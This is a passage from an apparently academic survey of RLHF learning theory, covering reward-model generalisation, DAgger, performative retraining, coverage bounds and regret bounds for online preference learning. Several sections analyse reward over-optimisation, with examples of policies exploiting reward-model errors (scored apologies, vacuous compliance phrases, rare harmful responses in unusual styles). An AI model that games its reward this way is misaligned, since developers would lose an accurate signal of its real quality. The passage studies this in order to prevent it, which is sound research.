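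In a real network, correcting one cluster changes the scores of others. This helps if one correction fixes many related errors, and hurts if it brings back an old one. The eluder dimension, which appears in regret bounds for preference learning, is one way to count the separate errors a class of models can contain.

### Why the order of the data matters

The cluster example needs many clusters, but a one-parameter class can fail in the same way. Suppose answers are acceptable up to some length θ and too long beyond it, with lengths scaled between 0 and 1. From 1,000 independent examples, any threshold that fits the data has an error rate of at most 0.4% with 95% probability.

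An adversary who chooses the order and the labels can make the learner wrong every time, even though some threshold always fits every label so far. The first answer has length 0.5. If the learner predicts "too long", the adversary labels it "acceptable", which puts θ at 0.5 or above, and the next answer has length 0.75. If the learner predicts "acceptable", the label is "too long" and the next length is 0.25. The adversary keeps halving the interval in this way. Predicting at random only reduces the expected number of mistakes to half the rounds if the adversary also picks the labels at random.

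The Littlestone dimension measures this weakness. It is defined using binary trees of questions in which the next question depends on the last answer, and it equals the depth of the deepest full tree for which every path of answers agrees with some model in the class. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, use thresholds as the standard example of the difference between the two settings. Thresholds have a VC dimension (the corresponding measure for independent data) of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. For yes-or-no predictions, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(T × dimension), up to a logarithmic factor, so this regret grows in proportion to T when the dimension is infinite.

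The difficulty depends on the order of the questions as well as on the hypothesis class. According to *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024), a learner that chooses its own order makes at most two mistakes on thresholds. A policy in RLHF is trained to get high scores, not specifically to cause mistakes, so the order it produces is less helpful than one the learner chooses and less harmful than one an adversary chooses.

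Computers also store thresholds with limited precision. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) gives a lower limit of about log d on the number of forced mistakes for a class with d thresholds. The 65,536 thresholds that 16 bits can encode therefore allow 16 forced mistakes, after which only one threshold remains. By the same kind of count, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters allows up to 16 billion forced mistakes.

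Smoothness is a better defence. Rakhlin and colleagues show that if the slope of the prediction with respect to length is limited, the class becomes learnable whatever order the examples arrive in. For such classes, they define a sequential version of the Rademacher complexity, in which each example may depend on the random signs before it, as in the tree of questions. The complexity is the largest value over all such trees.

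The expected gap between average risk and training loss is at most twice this complexity, for all models in the class at once and for any process that generates the data. The bound therefore applies to a network trained with many passes over comparisons from its own policy. The risk is again an average over the distributions of past rounds, so the bound does not cover the next round.

Rakhlin and colleagues also prove that the complexity of neural networks with limited weights shrinks as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that, for a two-layer network with 4,096 inputs, all limits set to 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is about 1.5 million for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The result proves that a good online learner exists but does not provide one. Retraining on all past data may not be such a learner. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*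 (2020) notes that minimising past loss can fail on classes that other online learners can handle.

### DAgger

Robotics researchers faced the problem of self-generated data before RLHF existed. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour. Once the policy makes a mistake, it may reach situations the expert never got into, where it has no training data and makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to H²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for H steps. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

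The DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation") runs the current policy, asks an expert what it would have done in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains on all of it. Retraining reward models in rounds on all past comparisons has the same structure, with human labellers as the expert.

With enough data per round, DAgger's guarantee is that at least one policy in the sequence has a loss, on the situations it creates itself, of at most

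ε_N + γ_N

plus a term for any rounds in which the expert shared control. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds, and γ_N is the learner's regret per round. So the result needs two conditions. Some policy in the class must do well on everything the learner's policies encountered, and the learner must have low regret, which Ross and colleagues obtain from strongly convex losses. With m sampled runs per round, the proof adds a Hoeffding-Azuma term that shrinks as 1/√(mN).

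In a kart-racing game, a policy trained only on a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger's policy no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies also got stuck, but they then received labels showing how to get free.

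The cluster example meets the first condition, since one model could be right about every cluster. When K is above 1,000, the example fails the second condition because the learner's regret is one error per round. A DAgger policy reaches new situations by accident, whereas RLHF trains the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

DAgger's guarantee covers some policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last one. Developers can find a good policy by testing each one on fresh data that it generates. For reward models, this means collecting new human comparisons of outputs from each saved policy.

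### Performative prediction

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study models that change their own data in this way. They call a model performatively stable if, on the data distribution it produces, no other model has lower expected loss. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

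In one of their examples, each person has a feature X of +1 or −1 and a yes-or-no outcome, with the probability of "yes" equal to 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ = ε = 0.2 and θ starts at 0, repeated retraining gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

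The model's risk on its own data is lowest at θ = 0.33 rather than at that value, because the predictions there are slightly wrong but push people towards more predictable outcomes. A reward model could similarly reduce its log loss by favouring responses that are easy to judge, so developers should not simply aim for the lowest loss after feedback.

Retraining does not always converge. Suppose a reward model is trained only on the latest round's comparisons and scores long answers higher. The policy then writes answers that are far too long, and people prefer the shorter ones. The retrained model scores short answers higher, so in the next round the answers are too short and people prefer the longer ones. Perdomo and colleagues give a one-parameter example of such a cycle, in which the parameter alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

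Their condition for convergence is

s < γ/L

where s is the sensitivity, the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and L limits how quickly its gradient changes. After each retraining, the distance to the stable model is then at most sL/γ times what it was before. Without strong convexity, smoothness or low sensitivity, retraining can fail to converge.

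In RLHF, sensitivity depends heavily on the penalty β for moving away from the reference model. If the reward difference between two responses changes by 0.1, the ideal policy's odds between them change by a factor of 1.1 when β = 1, but by about 150 when β = 0.02. The log loss of a linear head is also not strongly convex without an added penalty on the weights.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions, but also requires the data distribution to change smoothly with the predictions under a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence. Retraining then converges to a stable model if the set of functions the network can represent is convex. Otherwise, it converges only to a neighbourhood of a stable model.

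Their condition is hard to meet with confident reward models, because the log loss has a curvature of only 0.000045 at a reward difference of 10. If the prediction is the reward difference, the sensitivity in their formula must then be below about 2 × 10^(−9). Limiting reward differences to 1 raises this bound to about 0.07.

Farina and Perdomo's random choice among past models avoids these conditions. It also avoids having to find a single stable model, which can be intractable when feedback is strong and is impossible in some problems because none exists. In the one-parameter problem where retraining on the latest round alternates forever, retraining on all past data settles near 1/2, which is a good reason to keep old comparisons. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

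*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that, under strong feedback, suitably regularised retraining can converge towards the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, even if that part is weak. For a reward model, this part might be the human preferences that stay the same whatever the policy writes, but the theorems cover simpler models than neural networks.

### Changing annotators and preferences

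A reward model that does as well as the best fixed model can still be worthless if people's preferences change. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer 75% of the time in the first half of a run, and then new guidelines lead them to prefer the shorter one 75% of the time. The best fixed model gives even odds throughout and has an average log loss of 0.69 nats per comparison, while a model that switched when the guidelines changed would average 0.56.

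Theorists therefore also study regret against a moving comparator, a sequence of models u_1, …, u_T instead of a single one:

Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

No learner can do well against every sequence of comparator models, since a sequence could switch to the ideal model for each label. The bound therefore has to depend on the sequence's total drift, P = Σ ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖, where u_t is the comparator model at step t.

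The earlier proof for gradient descent needs only one change. When the comparator moves, the squared distance from the learner to it can grow by at most 4B times the length of the move. Adding this to the sum and choosing the best step size gives

regret ≤ BG √[T(1 + 4P/B)]

With no drift, this is the original BG√T. In the example, a head that scores the difference in length must move its weight from 1.1 to −1.1, so P = 2.2. With B = 5, G = 2 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.053 nats per comparison. The learner's average loss is therefore at most about 0.61, which is lower than that of any fixed model. However, developers need a rough estimate of P in advance, because the best step size depends on it.

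Steady drift is harder to handle than a single change. If the best head moves a distance v with every comparison, the regret bound per comparison levels off at G√(4Bv) as the run gets longer. Keeping the bound below 0.1 nats requires v to be under 0.000125, which is a total movement of less than 12.5 over 100,000 comparisons. The bound covers only comparisons made during the run. If the guidelines change after the last update, the final model can be wrong about most new comparisons.

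## From errors in the reward model to losses in the policy

The true reward lost to over-optimisation depends on the size of the reward model's errors on its training data and on how far the policy moves from that data.

### The coverage coefficient

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, combine these two quantities in one bound. Let e be the model's reward for a response minus the true reward, with both rewards between 0 and 1. Let w be the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability in the training data. The reward model overestimates the policy's average reward by the average of e over the policy's responses, which equals the average of w × e over the training data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

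|average error on the policy's responses| ≤ √E[w²] × √E[e²]

where both expectations are over the training data. The first factor is the coverage coefficient, C, and the second is the root mean squared error. C is 1 if the policy writes exactly what the training data contain. If the policy keeps only a fraction q of those responses, in their original proportions, C is 1/√q, so a policy confined to 1% of the training responses has a coefficient of 10.

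C also rises when the prompts in real use differ from those in the training data. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a response coefficient. If coding prompts make up 10% of the training data and 40% of real use, the prompt coefficient is 1.41.

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the initial policy, gives an exact value. Let u be a response's rank among the initial policy's responses, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The chance that all n candidates rank below u is uⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also w, because ranks are uniform under the initial policy. The average of its square is n²/(2n − 1), and therefore

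C = n / √(2n − 1)

which is close to √(n/2) for large n. The table applies this to a mean squared error of 0.01. The last column gives the actual overestimate for an invented reward model that gives the top score to 1% of responses whose true reward is 0, and scores everything else correctly.

| n | C | Bound on the overestimate | Overestimate if 1% of responses have an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
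| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 5.68 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 10.01 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

If the reward model were instead wrong by 0.1 on every response, its mean squared error would be the same, but the overestimate could not exceed 0.1 for any n. The bound is a worst case because it allows for all the error being on responses that the policy learns to produce more often. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality only if the error is proportional to w.

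### What the bound assumes

The policy must write only responses that could have appeared in the training data. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every response a nonzero probability, but C can then be very large.

The bound also depends on the squared error against the true reward, which preference labels usually do not reveal, as Tang and colleagues point out. The log loss can give an upper limit on this error if the true reward belongs to the class being fitted. Reward differences lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197. If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the initial policy, Pinsker's inequality then implies that the variance of the error among responses to the same prompt is at most 6.5 times the excess risk.

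The variance of the error is enough here because adding a constant to every score does not change which responses the policy prefers. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planners that optimise learned rewards, tightens a similar bound by subtracting the average error. For best-of-n, the same step replaces C with (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which is 1.13 at n = 4 and 5.59 at n = 64.

For a linear head whose reward differences cannot exceed 1, the earlier online-to-batch bound guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.020 nats after 100,000 comparisons. This only guarantees that the variance is at most 0.13. Guaranteeing a variance of at most 0.01, the figure in the table, would take about 17 million comparisons.

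Tang and colleagues' full theorem has two more error terms, one from evaluating the policy on a finite sample and one from clipping extreme values in the KL penalty. Scoring more of the policy's outputs reduces the sampling error but not the coverage term, because the same faulty reward model assigns the scores.

### The worst case for best-of-n

Bounding policy regret requires more than bounding the overestimate, because the reward model may underrate the best policy's responses. The regret bound therefore also depends on how well the training data cover the best policy.

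Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is √n times the reward model's root mean squared error. They also construct problems in which regret grows at this second rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the term. Even with the best choice of n, worst-case regret scales as the error to the power 2/3, so making the reward model eight times more accurate reduces worst-case regret only fourfold.

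Huang and colleagues instead penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is (C² − 1)/2. The ideal policy then multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its score, not exponentially, so an overrated response gains much less probability. With the right penalty strength, regret is at most of order C times the root mean squared error, where C is now the best policy's coefficient. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while their method's accuracy levelled off. However, the right penalty strength depends on the coverage and the error, and developers may not know either.

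### Low test error and high regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They measure the reward model's error as the average absolute error divided by the range of the true reward, and scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. A data distribution is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with error at most ε has regret below L.

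They show that any distribution giving every possible response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For single responses, it is sufficient for ε to be below about 0.7 × L × the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion and L is 0.1, this bound is about 7 × 10^(−11). The bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

In the negative result, ε is fixed first, and a data distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L produces only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε. To prove this, Fluri and colleagues construct a reward model that gives those responses the highest score and matches the true reward everywhere else. The model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and by at most the full reward range, so its average error is below ε, but the high-regret policy is still optimal for it.

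Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Answers can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, and the training data will contain almost no harmful answers in some of these styles. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, no data distribution is safe, because probabilities sum to 1 and so at least one policy's responses must have a total probability of at most ε. For an error of 1%, a hundred such styles would be enough.

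These results ignore how training selects a reward model, so a single bad one makes a distribution unsafe even if gradient descent would never find it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than this worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They also derive a set of linear inequalities that tests exactly whether a distribution is safe without a penalty, but computing them requires the true reward.

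### What a penalty changes

Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy gives a weaker positive guarantee. The trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the data cover every response, the reward model's error is small enough, and the reference policy was not already optimal for the penalised objective.

The negative result still holds, because a reward model can overcome any fixed KL penalty by overrating a rare response enough. Suppose the reference policy writes a harmful response, with true reward 0, once in 100 million times, and all its other responses have reward 1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes the harmful response half the time if the reward model gives it a score of 2.84. With β = 1, the same effect requires a score of 19.4. In both cases, the reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is below 0.0000002.

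Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF, measuring error in the predicted choice probabilities. An extreme score adds little to this error, since a probability can be wrong by at most 1.

Limiting the reward model's scores limits how much the policy can favour a rare response. If scores must stay between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the ideal policy can raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000, so a one-in-100-million response remains rare. With β = 0.02, the maximum factor is about 5 × 10^21, which is too large to guarantee that the response stays rare.

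### A bound based on stability

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study how much the trained policy would change if developers replaced one of the n training prompts. This approach does not involve the coverage coefficient. If the replacement would barely change the KL-penalised reward on any prompt, the policy performs about as well on new prompts as on the training prompts.

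The guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in fixed features, and the features seen in training to increasingly cover those of new prompts as n grows. The policy's shortfall on new prompts then shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Gradient ascent adds a term that shrinks as T^(−1/4) with the number of steps T. Stochastic gradient ascent adds one that shrinks as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

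Under the stronger assumption that the features vary in every direction, the true reward's parameters can be recovered exactly from enough prompts. With 4,096 features of norm at most 1 and true parameters of norm at most 5, this result requires about 2 × 10^14 prompts even in the most favourable case.

But the theorem also assumes that training uses the true rewards, so it does not account for reward-model error. If developers used a learned linear reward instead, the theorem would show that the policy scores well on new prompts according to the reward model, which is also true of an over-optimised policy.

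### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the true reward lost in practice. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised against them by best-of-n or PPO and tracked the gold score.

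The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

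Larger reward models had smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict peak scores. More data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size or amount of training data.

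Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random noise alone is unlikely to cause the fall in true reward. If each score were the true reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, true reward would rise on average by half as much as the score, rather than fall. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data.

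*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. A policy was asked for a company that gives back to its community, but it named none and repeated phrases about ensuring transparency, integrity and compliance. The reward model scored this response at 7.1, while the gold model scored it at −0.9. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

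### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability p of being relevant to a new prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

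σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term limits how strongly the policy can select good responses. The other term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, leaving the policy with no information about the rest. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and policy that reach this rate, up to constants. The result suggests that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of M.

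They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the peak gold score of best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and √log M fitted clearly better than log M only for the larger reward models. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

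Adding data therefore helps little, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. However, these experiments selected or reweighted responses from the initial policy and did not train a new one.

KL figures from different studies may not be comparable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model early in reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was 0.007 at the end. By Pinsker's inequality, divergences this small between whole responses could lower accuracy by at most 8 points. The observed fall may be larger because the logged figure is an average per token, or because the test sampled answers differently from training.

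### Reweighting old comparisons

Developers can try to correct for changes in the policy without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to old comparisons that the current policy is more likely to produce than the initial policy was. The weight is the current policy's probability of the first response times its probability of the second, divided by the same product for the initial policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial policy to write each response, the comparison has a weight of 9. In expectation, the weighted log loss on old data equals the ordinary log loss on comparisons from the current policy.

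This helps when no model in the class matches the true reward everywhere, so that the model that best fits the initial policy's responses differs from the one that best fits the current policy's. More data from the initial policy cannot remove that difference.

Weighting also increases variance. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on excess risk is the earlier Rademacher bound multiplied by the largest weight. For best-of-4 the largest weight is 16, which raises the linear head's bound from 0.11 to 1.7 nats. A common measure of the effective sample size divides the number of comparisons by the average squared weight, which here is C⁴. By that measure, 100,000 comparisons count as about 19,000 for best-of-4 and fewer than 100 for best-of-64.

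In a two-dimensional toy problem, three rounds of training with reward models reweighted by the unmodified probability ratio came close to the best policy, while ordinary PPO stagnated. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising the ratio to the power 0.001, so even a pair that has become a million times more likely has a weight of only about 1.01.

Their full method improved the policies. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, as measured by a gold reward model. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a test with a single run of each variant, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method with one reweighted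 retraining won 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so these experiments are weak evidence that the weights themselves help. A second reweighted retraining raised the win rate to 71.7%.

### The bounds and the measured losses

The coverage bound grows much faster than the measured losses. Between n = 64 and n = 60,000, the coverage coefficient rises from 5.7 to 173, a factor of 30. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the term that lowers the gold score, βd², only triples, because the KL divergence, d², rises from 3.2 to 10.0. Real reward models make errors on responses the policy reaches, but these errors are evidently much less concentrated there than the worst case allows.

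For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, C is hard to calculate, but it is always at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the training data. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound exceeds the trivial value of 1 for any policy with a divergence above 4.6 nats. Ackermann and colleagues plot policies at divergences of tens of nats. At 40 nats, the bound is useful only if the root mean squared error is below about 2 × 10^(−9).

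Fresh comparisons reduce C. If a fraction s of the training responses come from the policy itself, w cannot exceed 1/s, and C is at most 1/√s. With 10% of the data from the policy, C is at most 3.2 however far the policy has moved, and a mean squared error of 0.01 on the combined data limits the overestimate to 0.32. This limit applies to the policy that wrote those responses, and may not hold after that policy is trained further against the updated reward model.

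## Regret bounds proved for online learning from preferences

Each update in online RLHF changes the policy, so theorists analyse the whole sequence of updates. They bound policy regret, the total true reward lost over all rounds. Most of these bounds are proved in the same way, but they differ in how the learner chooses responses and in what they assume about people's preferences.

### The shared proof

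Suppose the learner has N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true reward. Each round, it fits a function, chooses responses and collects a label.

The learner picks the function with the lowest total log loss on all past comparisons, which is the maximum-likelihood fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of squared errors in its predicted probabilities for those comparisons is at most of order ln(N/δ), apart from a logarithm of the number of comparisons. This holds even though earlier fits influenced which responses people compared. The true function's loss is also close to the lowest, so the true function belongs to the confidence set, which contains all functions that fit nearly as well as the best one.

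An optimistic learner estimates each policy's reward using the most favourable reward function in the confidence set, then adopts the policy with the highest estimate. Because the true function is in the set, this estimate is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. The learner's regret in that round is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimates the adopted policy's reward, and new comparisons of that policy's responses can reveal the error.

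*Counting.* It remains to limit how often a function that fits the past can be wrong about the next comparison. For two functions f and g, let f_s and g_s be their predictions for comparison s. The uncertainty of comparison t is

U_t² = max over f and g of (f_t − g_t)² / (λ + Σ_{s<t} (f_s − g_s)²)

where λ is a small positive constant. It is large when two functions agree about the past but disagree now. The eluder dimension, D, is the largest possible sum of min(1, U_t²) over T comparisons in any order. This is the definition that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, and other papers use close variants. The squared error on comparison t is at most of order U_t² ln(N/δ), so

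total squared error on the next comparisons ≤ order of D ln(N/δ)

total regret ≤ order of √(T D ln(N/δ))

where the second line follows from the first by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

For linear rewards, D is roughly the number of features, d, times a logarithm. If feature vectors have norm at most 1, weights have norm at most 1/2 and λ = 1, the standard bound is D ≤ 2d ln(1 + 4T/d). With T = 100,000 comparisons, the bound is about 210 for ten features and 38,000 for 4,096. Once past comparisons cover every direction in feature space, each new comparison is a combination of earlier ones.

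This protection fails for a network with a single hidden unit. Let the reward be max(0, w·φ − 1/2), where w and the feature vector φ have length 1, and consider responses whose feature vectors are all at least 60 degrees apart. If w equals one of these vectors, that response has reward 1/2 and all the others have reward 0. A function can therefore be right about every earlier response and wrong about the next, as in the earlier example of overrated clusters. In 100 dimensions there can be more than a million such responses, and the maximum number grows exponentially with the dimension.

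The theorems generally make these assumptions:

- *Realisability.* The true reward function, or the best policy, belongs to the class that the learner fits.
- *A known form of preference.* This is usually the Bradley-Terry model.
- *Exact optimisation.* Each round, the learner finds the best fit in the whole class and the best policy for it.
- *Bounded rewards.* Otherwise the logistic function can become so flat that labels reveal almost nothing about reward differences.
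- *Independent prompts.* They all come from one distribution, although the responses may depend on the past.

### Exploring with a second policy or a bonus

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* drops the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes only that the probability of preferring one response to another belongs to a known class of functions, so people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle may leave no best response, so the goal is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time (leaving aside the KL penalty).

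The algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the Nash policy for the current fit, with no optimism. The second, called the enhancer, maximises uncertainty relative to the main policy, and people compare the two policies' responses. After about 2D rounds, at least one main policy is within ε of the Nash value, and the developers find it with a validation set. Each round needs 18T ln(2TN/δ)/ε² comparisons, where T is the number of rounds. If D is 50, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the model has ten 16-bit parameters, each of the 100 rounds needs about 21 million comparisons.

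Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, use optimism with a single trained policy. Their algorithm, XPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons and defines the reward as β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. XPO adds one term to the DPO objective, which lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy and so pushes the new policy towards less familiar ones.

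In place of the eluder dimension, the XPO bound uses coverability, C. This is the largest probability ratio between any policy in the class and a single data distribution, chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. With A possible responses to a prompt, C is at most A. If rewards have range R and the policy's implied rewards have a similar range, the best policy in the run falls short of the optimum by at most about

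R e^(2R) √(C ln N / T)

Xie and colleagues also prove that some deliberate exploration is necessary. Their example has two responses, and the reference policy rarely generates the better one. With constant probability, online DPO without an exploration bonus stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for exp(1/(8β))/2 rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report that the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02.

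### Exponential dependence on the reward range

The factor e^(2R) comes from the logistic function. Labels can be used to estimate probabilities, and an error in probability is converted to an error in reward by dividing by the function's slope, which is 0.000045 at a reward difference of 10. In the XPO bound, a reward range of 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by e^20, or about 485 million.

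Part of the problem is which responses the learner compares. Li and Yan give an example with a maximum reward of 10 and three responses, whose rewards are 10, 8 and 0. The reference policy almost always writes the worst one. If every comparison includes a response from the reference policy, as in XPO, the two good responses win 99.995% and 99.966% of the time, and it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that a learner that always includes a reference response can, with probability at least 1/64, lose at least 0.01 per round for about 11,000 rounds.

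Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, because an optimistic learner may favour two responses when how each compares with a third is uncertain, and then keep comparing the two with each other. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure optimism relative to the current policy. Their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T comparisons, with no exponential factors. However, it includes a factor of A² and is proved only for a fixed list of A responses with no prompts. Even with β = 0 and only 1,000 possible responses, the bound becomes informative only after about 10^12 comparisons.

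*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence on R in a setting with prompts. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy to win comparisons against a fixed opponent, then uses that policy as the next opponent. Beating a much weaker opponent well over half the time is enough to improve the reward by a constant amount, so about R stages bring the opponent close to the best policy. After that, reward differences are small, where the logistic function is steep. The number of comparisons grows as dR⁷ ln N/ε². At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while the corresponding factor for XPO is above 10^17.

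The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, but an appendix replaces it with a more general condition. SE-POPO's gain in practice was small. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO with no exploration bonus, as judged by the preference model used in training.

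Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses the confidence set for caution instead of optimism. The policy maximises its advantage over the previous policy under the least favourable reward function in the set, while a separate policy collects informative comparisons. For linear rewards, regret is at most of order κd√T, and Jia proves that no algorithm can do better than order d√T. These bounds differ by a factor of κ, the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope, which again grows exponentially with the reward range. With 4,096 features and reward differences of up to 10, the upper bound becomes informative only after about 2 × 10^15 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

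### Why a KL penalty allows logarithmic regret

Without a penalty, a small error in the reward can change which response the policy picks, and the loss can be as large as the error. A KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. Near the optimum the penalised objective is almost flat, so small errors in the policy cost very little. Kang gives an exact formula for the penalised regret of a policy π̂ that is optimal for the fitted reward:

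regret = β × KL(π̂ from the best penalised policy)

When the reward error is small, the regret is about the variance of the error divided by 2β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true reward difference is 0.5, and β = 1. Estimating the difference as 0.6 gives a regret of 0.0012, and halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the regret to 0.0003.

Regret now depends on the squared errors, and the shared proof bounds their sum by D ln(N/δ), with no factor of √T. For linear rewards, D grows as ln T, so the regret grows only logarithmically.

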